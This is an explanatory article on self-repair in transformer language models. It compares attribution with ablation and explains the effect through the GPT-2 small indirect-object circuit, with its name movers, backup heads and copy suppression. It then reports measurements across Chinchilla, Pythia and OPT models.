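# Self-repair in language models: why removing a component can matter less than its attribution suggests

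## What do attribution and ablation measure, and why were they expected to agree?

Self-repair is a language model's tendency to lose less than expected when an experimenter removes one of its parts, because later parts make up some of the loss. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Most are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of artificial neurons that processes each position separately.

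Self-repair was discovered in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in this field often want to know which parts of a model produced a particular answer, and they have two standard methods. They can run the model normally and calculate how far each part's output pushed it toward the answer (attribution), or they can disable a part and measure how much worse the answer gets (ablation). Ablation often gives a much smaller number than attribution, though one would expect the two to be about equal or ablation's to be larger. Both methods rely on some simple arithmetic at the end of the network, and the discrepancy is hard to describe without it.

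### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector looked up in a table. Each attention layer and each MLP then reads the current vector, computes an output and adds it to the stream. The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and every layer's output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) call anything that adds its output to the stream a component. An analyst can split the sum by layer or more finely, because an attention layer's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, and an MLP's is the sum of its neurons' outputs.

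The model converts the final vector into a prediction in two steps. It first normalises the vector by dividing it by a scale σ that grows with the vector's length. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that uses RMSNorm, in which σ is the root mean square of the vector's entries. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a logit for each token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, while adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. McGrath and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit before they measure anything, as do Rushing and Nanda. Other experimenters use the logit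 margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a competing answer.

Write c₀, c₁, …, cₙ for the outputs of the components and w for the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. Then

logit of the answer = (c₀·w + c₁·w + … + cₙ·w) / σ

where the dot product c·w measures how far an output points along w. If σ were a fixed number, this would be a plain sum with one term for each component. It is not quite that, since σ depends on the whole vector and so on every component at once. Analysts get round the difficulty by running the model once, noting σ and treating it as a constant. With σ frozen, the term cₖ·w/σ is the direct logit attribution of component k. Suppose three components have dot products of 6, 3 and −1, and σ is 4. Their attributions are 1.5, 0.75 and −0.25, the answer's logit is 2.0, and the third component is working against the answer.

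### Direct, indirect and total effect

Attribution is calculated from a single run of the model. To compare it with an intervention, McGrath and colleagues use the notation of causal inference. They treat the network as a causal model in which the prompt u is the external condition and determines every activation by a fixed rule. The expression Y(u | do(Z = z′)) is the value Y takes on prompt u when Z is overwritten with z′ and everything after it is computed as usual. In medicine or economics, researchers usually have to argue about the causal graph, but researchers studying a language model know the whole graph, including every parameter, and can read every variable and repeat any intervention.

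Let Y be the answer's logit and Z the output of one component. Let z be the value of Z in the intact run, a forward pass with nothing altered inside the model, and z′ the replacement. The total effect of the replacement is

TE = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z)).

The second term is just the intact logit, since overwriting Z with the value it already had does nothing. All later components are free to respond to the change, so the total effect is what an ablation experiment measures. For the direct effect, the experimenter also holds every other variable M at its intact value m(u):

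DE = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u | do(Z = z)).

The indirect effect is the change in the output when Z keeps its intact value but the variables between Z and the output take the values they would have had after the ablation.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure an attention head's total, direct and indirect effects by replacing its output with another vector. To measure the total effect, researchers replace the output at the head and let the rest of the model run. For the direct effect, they let the whole model run unchanged, then subtract the head's output from the final residual stream and add the replacement. For the indirect effect, they replace the output at the head and let the model run, then subtract the replacement from the final residual stream and add the original output back.

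With the second recipe in view, the link to attribution takes one line. Swapping cₖ for a replacement c̃ₖ at the end leaves every other term of the sum as it was, and with σ frozen those terms cancel when one subtracts the intact logit from the new one:

DE = (c̃ₖ·w − cₖ·w) / σ.

If the replacement is a vector of zeros, the first term vanishes, and the direct effect of the ablation equals the component's attribution with the sign reversed. Ablating a component with an attribution of 1.5 directly lowers the logit by 1.5. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the term c̃ₖ·w/σ remains. McGrath and colleagues call it typically negligible if the experimenter chooses the other prompts sensibly, since a replacement output that still strongly favored the same answer would hardly count as an ablation. Rushing and Nanda use "direct effect" more conveniently, to mean the contribution cₖ·w/σ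 itself, which is what the component's own output adds to the logit. They write ΔDE for its change under ablation.

The derivation also assumes that σ stays fixed. In a real ablation, removing a component changes the length of the final vector and therefore σ, and this change in σ accounts for part of the gap between the two measures.

Direct effects also omit indirect influence by definition. Only a component at the position where the model makes its prediction can have a direct effect, because an attention head has to move anything written at an earlier position to that one. McGrath and colleagues found early layers with large total effects and almost no direct effect, as one would expect of layers that prepare information for later ones. Attribution therefore can't fully measure importance, which is one reason ablation looked like the more complete measure.

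### What goes in the removed component's place

Ablation replaces a component's output. The later layers still read whatever is in the component's slot, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value to put there, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt.

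Nothing in training makes zero a neutral replacement for a head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits that output into an average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant, so a researcher can isolate one narrow task and leave generic grammar processing alone. The measurement therefore depends on the choice of prompts, since ablating the same head against two different sets of prompts removes different information.

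Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average and runs the model once, whereas resample ablation runs the model with many natural outputs and averages the effects. McGrath and colleagues prefer resample ablation because every replacement is a vector that the component really produces, but they drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and still saw substantial variance from one to the next. Mean ablation can leak information when the experimenter averages position by position, because only the longest prompt reaches the last position and the "mean" there is that prompt's own value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes this leak and proposes optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that minimizes the model's loss. Zero ablation remains common. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it in the main experiments and repeats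 them with mean ablation in an appendix as a check.

How much the choice of ablation matters depends on the question. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the experimenters first replaced the components their method had identified as necessary for a prediction, and the three kinds of ablation agreed to within seven percentage points on a baseline model. They then kept only the circuit, the small set of components supposed to produce the prediction, and replaced everything outside it. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation, 5 percent under mean ablation and 3 percent under resampling. Zero ablation made the circuit look better because much of what lies outside it suppresses the answer, and zeroing removes that suppression.

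Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) quantify the same worry in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Their prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. For any neuron, they call its intact value a dose of +1, its value on the partner prompt −1 and the midpoint 0. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, well past the −1 that stands for "false". On the false statement, setting it to zero gives +2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average but not for every pair, and the dose from a resampled value depends on the donor prompt. An ablation effect therefore varies with the replacement value, and two papers that ablate the same component may have moved it by different amounts or even in different directions.

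### Why ablation should have given the larger number

Ablating a component removes its own contribution to the logit (the direct effect) and may also break later components that rely on its output. As McGrath and colleagues explain, we would therefore ordinarily expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, and the two to be equal for a component with nothing after it.

Sometimes the measures agree. The attention head that Gould and colleagues studied in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They measured the head's usefulness by how much it reduces the model's prediction error, and estimated the share that comes from this kind of counting. With resample ablation, the share was 33 percent by direct effect, 30 percent by total effect and about 6 percent by indirect effect. They took the low indirect figures as some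 evidence that little of the head's work on counting passes through later components.

The general argument, however, assumes that later components use the ablated component's output in ways that either help the answer or don't affect it. If a later component was cancelling part of that output, or supplies a substitute when it is removed, the indirect effect has the opposite sign to the direct effect and the total effect shrinks. In Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues found that attribution was larger than the ablation effect for most prompts and layers.

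Rushing and Nanda turn the discrepancy into a quantity. Let Δlogit be the logit of the correct token after ablation minus its logit in the intact run, and ΔDE the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Then

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

In one example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. After resample ablation the head contributes roughly nothing, so the change in its direct effect, ΔDE, is about −0.5. If nothing else in the model changed, the logit would also fall by about 0.5. It falls by only 0.2, so self-repair, the change in the logit minus ΔDE, is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

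Since Δlogit is the total effect and ΔDE the direct effect, the difference between them is essentially the indirect effect, plus any change in σ. It measures how the rest of the network responded, and calling that response "repair" is an interpretation. The difference can be positive or negative. When a head's direct effect is negative, its self-repair is expected to be negative too. When the direct effect is positive but the self-repair is negative, Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components do worse without the head. The ordinary expectation was that removing a head would normally cause such breakage.

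A newer formulation starts from the intact logit margin. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, subtract from it the direct effects of the ablated heads, a sum they call the deficit D. The result is a no-response baseline, the margin that the model would show if no other component changed its output and σ stayed put. They then measure the actual fall in the margin, the harm H, and count D − H as repair. This is Rushing and Nanda's quantity applied to a margin, and its advantage is that it divides exactly:

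H = D − R − B − N.

R is the change in the contributions of heads already known to lower the answer's logit, B is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and N covers the final normalisation. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the answer from the prompt produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression (R) contributed 0.32 and the remaining heads and MLP layers (B) contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation (N). Because B is a net figure, it can be small even when individual components change a lot in opposite directions.

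### Two networks with the same scores

You can work out by hand why Gupta and colleagues separate R from B, using two tiny networks without normalisation. In each, a component A writes an amount a to the answer's logit, with a = 1.0 in the intact run and a = 0 after zero ablation. A single later component C reads what A wrote and adds its own contribution.

In the erasure network, C always writes −0.7a, which cancels most of A's contribution. The intact output is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. When A is removed, C has nothing to cancel, so the output is 0. Rushing and Nanda use the same proportion to illustrate erasure, and they call the loss of this cancellation "anti-erasure". In the backup network, C writes 0.7(1 − a). It adds nothing while A is at full strength, so the output is 1.0. When A is removed, C writes 0.7, so the output is 0.7.

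| | Erasure network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| C writes in the intact run | −0.7 | 0 |
| Intact output | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Output with A at zero | 0 | 0.7 |
| Attribution to A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ablation effect of A | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A's attribution is 1.0 and its ablation effect is −0.3 in both networks, so these two numbers alone can't show which mechanism is at work. In the erasure network, the answer receives only 0.3 logits before ablation, all of which depend on A, so removing A leaves none. In the backup network, the answer receives the full 1.0, and 70 percent of it remains after A is removed. McGrath and colleagues give a more extreme pair of networks, in which the later component either completely cancels the earlier one or completely replaces it. Ablating the earlier component then has no effect in either network, though the output of the network with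 cancellation was zero from the start.

As functions of a, the two outputs are 0.3a and 0.7 + 0.3a, which differ only by a constant. Attribution to A measures A's own term, and ablating A measures the drop in output from a = 1 to a = 0, so neither detects the constant. The networks do differ in C's direct effect in the intact run, which is −0.7 in one and 0 in the other. But in a model with thousands of heads and neurons, a researcher has to know which of them acts as C.

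Deleting a component tests only a single point, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on or responds in proportion to the change in its input. Ahmad and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies of self-repair. Suppose C in a third network writes nothing while a is above 0.25 and writes 0.7 once a falls below it. At a = 1 and a = 0, this switch network behaves exactly like the backup network, and C's direct effect is also the same. Only an intermediate value distinguishes them. At a = 0.5, the backup network gives 0.85 and the switch network gives 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues call a later component a counterweight if its contribution rises in proportion as an upstream signal is withdrawn. By that definition, C is a counterweight in both the erasure network and the backup network, with a slope of −0.7 in each, but not in the switch network.

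## What happens when the heads that supply the answer are removed from GPT-2 small?

GPT-2 small contains real counterparts of both the erasure network and the backup network. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, small enough for researchers to trace what individual heads do throughout a task. On one task, a few heads in late layers write the answer, other heads partly cancel it, and a third group contributes little until the main heads are removed. This was the first known example of self-repair and is still the most closely measured.

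### The task and its circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing answer is "John", the subject, who appears twice. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the model's logit margin, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name on 99.3 percent of the prompts.

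A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. The heads influence one another mostly through attention. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors for that position and every earlier one. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query, and copies information from them. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends by writing something into the residual stream that changes the later head's query.

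Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, write the answer. The first number is the layer, counted from zero, and the second is the head within that layer. At the last position of the prompt, they attend to "Mary" with an average probability of 0.59 and copy that name to the output, which raises its logit. They copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a single name, that name's logit was among the top five more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

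Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" (S stands for the repeated subject). They attend to the second "John" and write a signal that enters the name movers' queries and lowers their attention to the first "John". The signal carries both the name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more. Earlier heads that detect repeated words supply this information.

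Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, which lowers that name's logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's prediction, which would reduce the training loss when the model is wrong.

### How the backups turned up

Researchers found these heads using path patching. This method takes a head's output on a second prompt, in which three unrelated names replace the originals, and substitutes it only along the head's path to the logits. All other attention heads keep their intact outputs, but the MLP layers can still respond, so the result is very close to a direct effect but not identical to one.

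Wang and colleagues then used mean ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, which removes the particular name that the head would copy. They had also tried zero ablation but found its results noisy.

Wang et al. (2022) found that several types of head in the circuit came in multiple copies, so they checked whether they had missed any name movers, the heads that supply the answer. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, the model's margin for the correct name over the wrong one fell by only 5 percent. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that heads with slight positive effects in the intact model had become the main contributors. They kept eight of these, which they called backup name mover heads. Each had no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2 percent, a threshold they described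 as arbitrary.

The eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact run. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) look much like weak name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, head 11.2 favors "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John". After the ablation, the negative name movers reduced the margin less than before, and one of them, 10.7, increased it.

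Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that omits both the backup heads and the negative heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. A researcher who checked the circuit only against the intact model would therefore have had little reason to include the backups. The omission showed only when they ablated further heads in both the circuit and the model, and the model kept much more of its margin than the simpler circuit did.

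### The hand-off in numbers

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and recorded the direct contribution of each group of heads before and after ablation. They used zero ablation with a single sentence template and 96 prompts for each of four random seeds, so their percentages may differ from the earlier ones. When they set the outputs of all three name movers to zero, the margin fell 11 percent, from 2.57 to 2.29. The table splits the margin into the heads' contributions and a remainder, found by subtraction, which covers the MLP layers and the embeddings.

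| Contribution to the margin | Intact run | Name movers at zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Remainder | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Attribution in the intact run assigns nearly the whole margin to the name movers, but ablating them reduces the margin by about a ninth of what they contribute. The rest of the network makes up the other 2.24. The backups supply half of that. The other 133 heads supply slightly more than half, because their combined contribution rises from −0.77 to +0.39. Gong and colleagues do not break this change down by head, but the 133 include the two negative name movers, and weakening those two would raise the total. The usual description, in which spare heads take over from the missing ones, covers only about half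 of the repair.

The backups respond in proportion to the damage. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest effect by itself, and measured how much further the margin fell when they also ablated a backup. The average drop per backup was 0.046 with all name movers present, then 0.059, 0.083 and finally 0.102 with all three gone. For randomly chosen heads, the drop stayed between 0.01 and 0.02. In a second test, they scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, and the drop from ablating a backup grew almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This matches what Ahmad and colleagues call a "counterweight", although an average over eight heads and many prompts could also hide individual heads that switch on at different thresholds.

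When all three name movers are removed, the backup heads' direct contribution triples, but their output vectors grow only about 15 percent longer on average. Much of the change must therefore come from the direction of the vectors. For example, head 10.6 already gives "Mary" an attention of 0.29 in the intact run but adds only 0.07 to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

### Why freezing the backups costs only 0.57

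A rise in direct contribution doesn't prove that the output depends on it. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated the name movers and then held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact run. The backups stayed in place but could not respond to the loss. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so part of the model's resilience does depend on their response. (The backups' contribution in the intact run is also 0.57, but that is a coincidence.)

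The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, but preventing that rise had a total effect of only 0.57. Unlike the direct effect, the total effect includes the response of later components. Six of the eight backups are in layers 9 and 10, so at least one later layer of attention heads reads their output. If the backups write less of "Mary", the negative heads after them have less to cancel, and other heads may make up part of the loss. On this reading, much of the 0.54 difference is self-repair that compensates for the backups.

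Ablating the eight backups along with the three name movers lowers the margin by 1.30, which is 1.02 more than ablating the name movers alone. With the name movers gone, the backups were contributing 1.68, so the network made up part of this loss as well. About half of the original margin survives without any of the eleven heads. The effects of ablating the eleven one by one add up to only 0.67.

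Normalisation probably accounts for some of the gap too. Gong and colleagues calculated each contribution using the normalisation from the run in which they measured it. If removing the name movers shortens the final vector, σ falls and every remaining output counts for more. The backups' contributions would then rise somewhat even if their outputs were the same as in the intact run, so freezing those outputs would not remove that part of the rise. When the experimenters fixed the normalisation scales throughout the model at their intact values, the backups kept about 80 percent of the growth in their ablation effects. They measured that growth over the whole output distribution, so the 80 percent can't be applied directly to the margin.

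No experiment has yet measured how much of the 0.54 comes from each of the two causes. Gong and colleagues also warn against treating the loss from freezing heads as a share of the total repair. When they froze a different set of eight heads, whose activity tracks that of the name movers in the intact run, the margin fell by 1.97, although on average only three of them were documented backups. The eight backups are therefore known to be part of the response, but there is no reason to think the list of backups is complete.

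### Copy suppression

The negative heads restore the margin by a different route. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does by studying it on ordinary web text. Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Three things happen in sequence:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that has already appeared. The residual stream at the last position now points partly along the direction that raises the logit of "love".
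2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream, and the query matches the key of the earlier "love". The head attends back to that word.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of whatever word it attends to. "Love" becomes less likely, and "war" gains by comparison.

They called this copy suppression, and much of their evidence comes directly from the head's weights. They built a query from the output direction of each token in the vocabulary and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, the best match was the token itself. They also calculated which logits the head would lower if it attended to a given token. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten lowered most. When they ablated everything that head 10.7 does except copy suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's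 predictions, measured by how far the ablation moved the output distribution.

In the IOI task, as in the erasure network, the prediction triggers its own suppression. The name movers write "Mary" into the stream, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 then attend to "Mary" and lower her logit, though not enough to change the model's answer. Without the name movers, there is much less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing only the input that these two heads receive from the name movers with its value on prompts about other people. The heads' preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" almost disappeared, leaving a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. When the heads stop attending to "Mary", they stop lowering her logit, and the margin recovers part of what it lost.

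One of the two negative heads also compensates for the other. Head 11.10 reads the residual stream after head 10.7 has written to it, so when 10.7 has already suppressed a word, 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. This route through 11.10 explains up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error.

To find out how much of the IOI repair comes from the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues compared the direct contribution of every head downstream of the name movers before the ablation (x) and after it (y). They defined the share of a head c as

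share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i),

where the sum runs over all the downstream heads. The shares of the two negative heads add up to 39 percent. This is a share of the net rise in direct contributions, so it is neither 39 percent of the original margin nor 39 percent of what the name movers supplied. Heads whose contributions fall after the ablation make the denominator smaller and everyone else's share larger. The figure also belongs to one task in one small model. It fits with the later measurements, in which the heads outside the backup group supplied about half of the rise, but the two experiments used different set-ups and their percentages can't simply be combined.

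### What triggers the backups

When the name movers predict a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. A negative head lowers the logit of the name it attends to, while a backup head raises it. When the name movers are removed, both groups therefore shift the margin in the same direction, because the negative heads lower the logit of "Mary" less and the backup heads raise it more. McDougall and colleagues found this pattern in the weights by combining the matrix that determines what a name mover writes with the matrix that determines where a later head attends, then ranking 141 first names by the attention each would receive.

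They could not say which part of the name movers' output lowers the backups' attention. Copy suppression is supposed to depend on the direction in the residual stream that raises Mary's logit, so they tested that direction. They split the change that ablation makes in the name movers' output into the part along this direction and the rest, then edited one part or the other into the queries of the later heads, with the normalisation scale fixed. Leaving out the Mary direction made little difference to how much most backups contributed.

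McDougall and colleagues got a similar result in a second experiment, where they added increasing amounts of name mover 9.9's output to the queries of later heads. The negative heads attended more to "Mary" as the amount grew, even when only the part along the Mary direction was added. Adding that part alone did not produce the expected fall in the backup heads' attention. Something else in the name movers' output must suppress their attention, but McDougall and colleagues did not identify what it represents.

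Their simple account of the negative heads has a similar gap. When they broke down head 10.7's preference for "Mary" over "John" by source, the name movers contributed most, but the part of their output outside the "Mary" direction mattered slightly more than the part along it. Copy suppression of a predicted word therefore only partly explains why this head attends to "Mary".

The signal, whatever it is, acts on heads that already attend partly to the answer. Gong and colleagues found that in the intact run, the eight backup heads give "Mary" an average attention of 0.19 from the last position, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 11.2 is an exception. It attends mainly to "John" in the intact run and copies his name, but it still supported "Mary" once the name movers were removed.

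## How common and how strong is self-repair across models?

The name mover results come from one task in one small model. Researchers have since looked for self-repair in larger models, on ordinary text, and in models that also process images, and have found it in most cases. Depending on the model and the experiment, the rest of the network restores between almost none of the lost contribution and more than was lost.

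### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues studied how their 7-billion-parameter model recalls facts. They took 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and cut each off just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last position of each prompt, they measured how much each attention and MLP layer mattered to the logit of the model's top-ranked token, first by attribution and then by resample ablation.

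Attribution and ablation correlated only weakly except in the late layers, which have few layers after them that could respond to an ablation. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation by a later attention layer is called the Hydra effect. Several later MLP layers also lowered the top token's logit less than they had before the ablation.

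They repeated this for every layer on every prompt and added up the changes in all the layers after the ablated one. For each ablated attention layer, they fitted a line relating the layer's direct effect to this combined response. The slope measures how many logits the later layers restore for each logit removed, and the variance explained measures how reliably the direct effect predicts the response. The variance explained peaked at 92 percent at layer 23 of 32, which means that the response there was nearly proportional to the damage, not that the network repaired 92 percent of it. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, and McGrath and colleagues estimate that the later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle of the network.

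The kind of response changed with depth. After ablations in early layers, attention layers accounted for much more of the change than MLPs did. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. The most predictable compensation in the model is therefore anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues credit the 92 percent to the Hydra effect, but that effect is almost absent at this layer if the term means only that a later attention layer does more.

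These experiments cover one model and one kind of prompt, and they remove whole layers. They do not show whether later layers replace the information the removed layer would have passed on, or only its effect on the logit.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated a smaller component, one attention head at a time, and used a broader range of text. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on passages from the Pile, the collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained. They ran the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models on a million tokens each, and larger models such as Llama-7B on fewer. They too used resample ablation, but they measured the logit of the token that actually came next in the text.

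Most heads contribute noticeably to only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect noise. For each head, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of each model family showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete, and removing a head still worsened the model's predictions by a small but noticeable amount. Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no other head or MLP reads their output, so only the final normalisation could compensate.

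Rushing and Nanda found that ablating single heads gave results as irregular as those in the Chinchilla study. They had expected more regularity because they suspected that the study's weak correlation came from removing so much at once. They plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For head 20.14, the direct effect was often substantial but had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. On some tokens the repair was larger than the original direct effect, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70 percent repair for all late heads, fits the data.

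This variation makes it hard to state repair as a percentage. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.02 on a token's logit, and ablating the head raises that logit by 0.04. Its self-repair is 0.04 − (−0.02) = 0.06, or 300 percent of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. To report a percentage, Rushing and Nanda dropped the tokens with small direct effects and capped each remaining value between 0 and 100. A capped average of 30 percent is still ambiguous, because it could come from 30 percent repair on every token or from full repair on 30 percent of tokens and none on the rest.

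They also noticed informally that some heads seemed to have no repair, including previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Later evidence on induction heads is mixed. Gong and colleagues ablated four kinds of head, including induction heads, in three versions of the test each. They ranked the surviving heads by how much the effect of ablating them had grown, and again by how much behavior suffered when each one was frozen at its output from the intact model. The two rankings correlated positively in 11 of the 12 tests and for all four kinds of head. This suggests that other heads do respond when induction heads are ablated, but it doesn't show how much of the lost behavior they restore.

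*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared the five strongest induction heads in each of several models with the much larger community of heads to which they belong. Compensation was strongest in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. In four models, however, ablating the five heads alone did matter. In those models, the loss from removing the five plus the loss from removing the rest of the community was well over the loss from removing the whole community. If each group could stand in for the other, the sum would be less than the joint loss. Whether induction heads have backups therefore seems to depend on the model.

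### Repair shrinks in larger models

Gupta and colleagues tested how repair changes with size by running the indirect object task on six Pythia models. The comparison is unusually clean because all six were trained on the same data in the same order. The models' answers on this task come from what Gupta and colleagues call retrieval heads, which have the same role as the name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing ten of these heads removes a much larger direct contribution in some models than in others, so they adjusted the ablation in each model to remove roughly 0.8 logits. They fixed all their choices on one set of prompts and measured the results on 2,000 new ones. In the table, the share repaired is the removed contribution minus the fall in the margin, divided by the removed contribution.

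| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the margin | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smaller models, the margin ended slightly above its intact value, so the network more than made up for the loss. In the three larger models, more than half of the loss reached the output. Most of the drop in self-repair occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

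Part of the explanation is that large models have less suppression to release. In the intact run, the copy-suppression heads of Pythia-410M subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin, or a quarter of it. In Pythia-12B they subtract about 0.2 logits, or 5 percent. Weaker suppression supplied two thirds of the repair in the smallest model but almost none in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other attention heads made up for the loss. In the 1B model, a single head accounted for at least 90 percent of the positive response. The cause of full repair therefore differs among small models.

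Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models need more suppression because they overshoot. When they decoded the residual stream after each layer, the margin in the four smaller models peaked partway through and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. But when they used a different score, which compares the answer with the average of all other tokens, it peaked at the final layer in every model.

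The larger models still respond to the damage. In Pythia-12B, the net change in the remaining attention heads restored only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues fixed the 34 heads that had responded most helpfully at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.30. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, freezing the backup heads lowered the margin by only about half as much as their direct contributions had raised it. One possible explanation for the 12B result is that many heads change in opposite directions and largely cancel in the net figure, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

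Self-repair depends on how much is removed as well as on the size of the model. In GPT-2 XL, the other heads and MLP layers supplied about half of the repair when ten heads were ablated. When twenty or more were ablated, they supplied at least twice as much as weaker suppression did. Weaker suppression can restore little more than the 0.41 logits that suppression subtracts in the intact run. Normalisation never added more than 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 ablated heads it made the damage slightly worse.

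A second family, OPT, supports part of the trend. Across four OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of the loss that remained after suppression weakened increased with model size. The evidence is limited, however, because all the prompts follow the indirect object template, there is only one trained model of each size, and the largest model overall has 12 billion parameters.

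### Damage that leaves the heads running

Ablation puts a model into a state that it would rarely reach on its own, so self-repair might be a reaction to artificial damage. Quantisation is a more realistic test. It stores weights at lower precision to save memory, and the affected heads keep working, though less accurately. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit integers, using a deliberately poor rounding grid. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up about two thirds of the loss.

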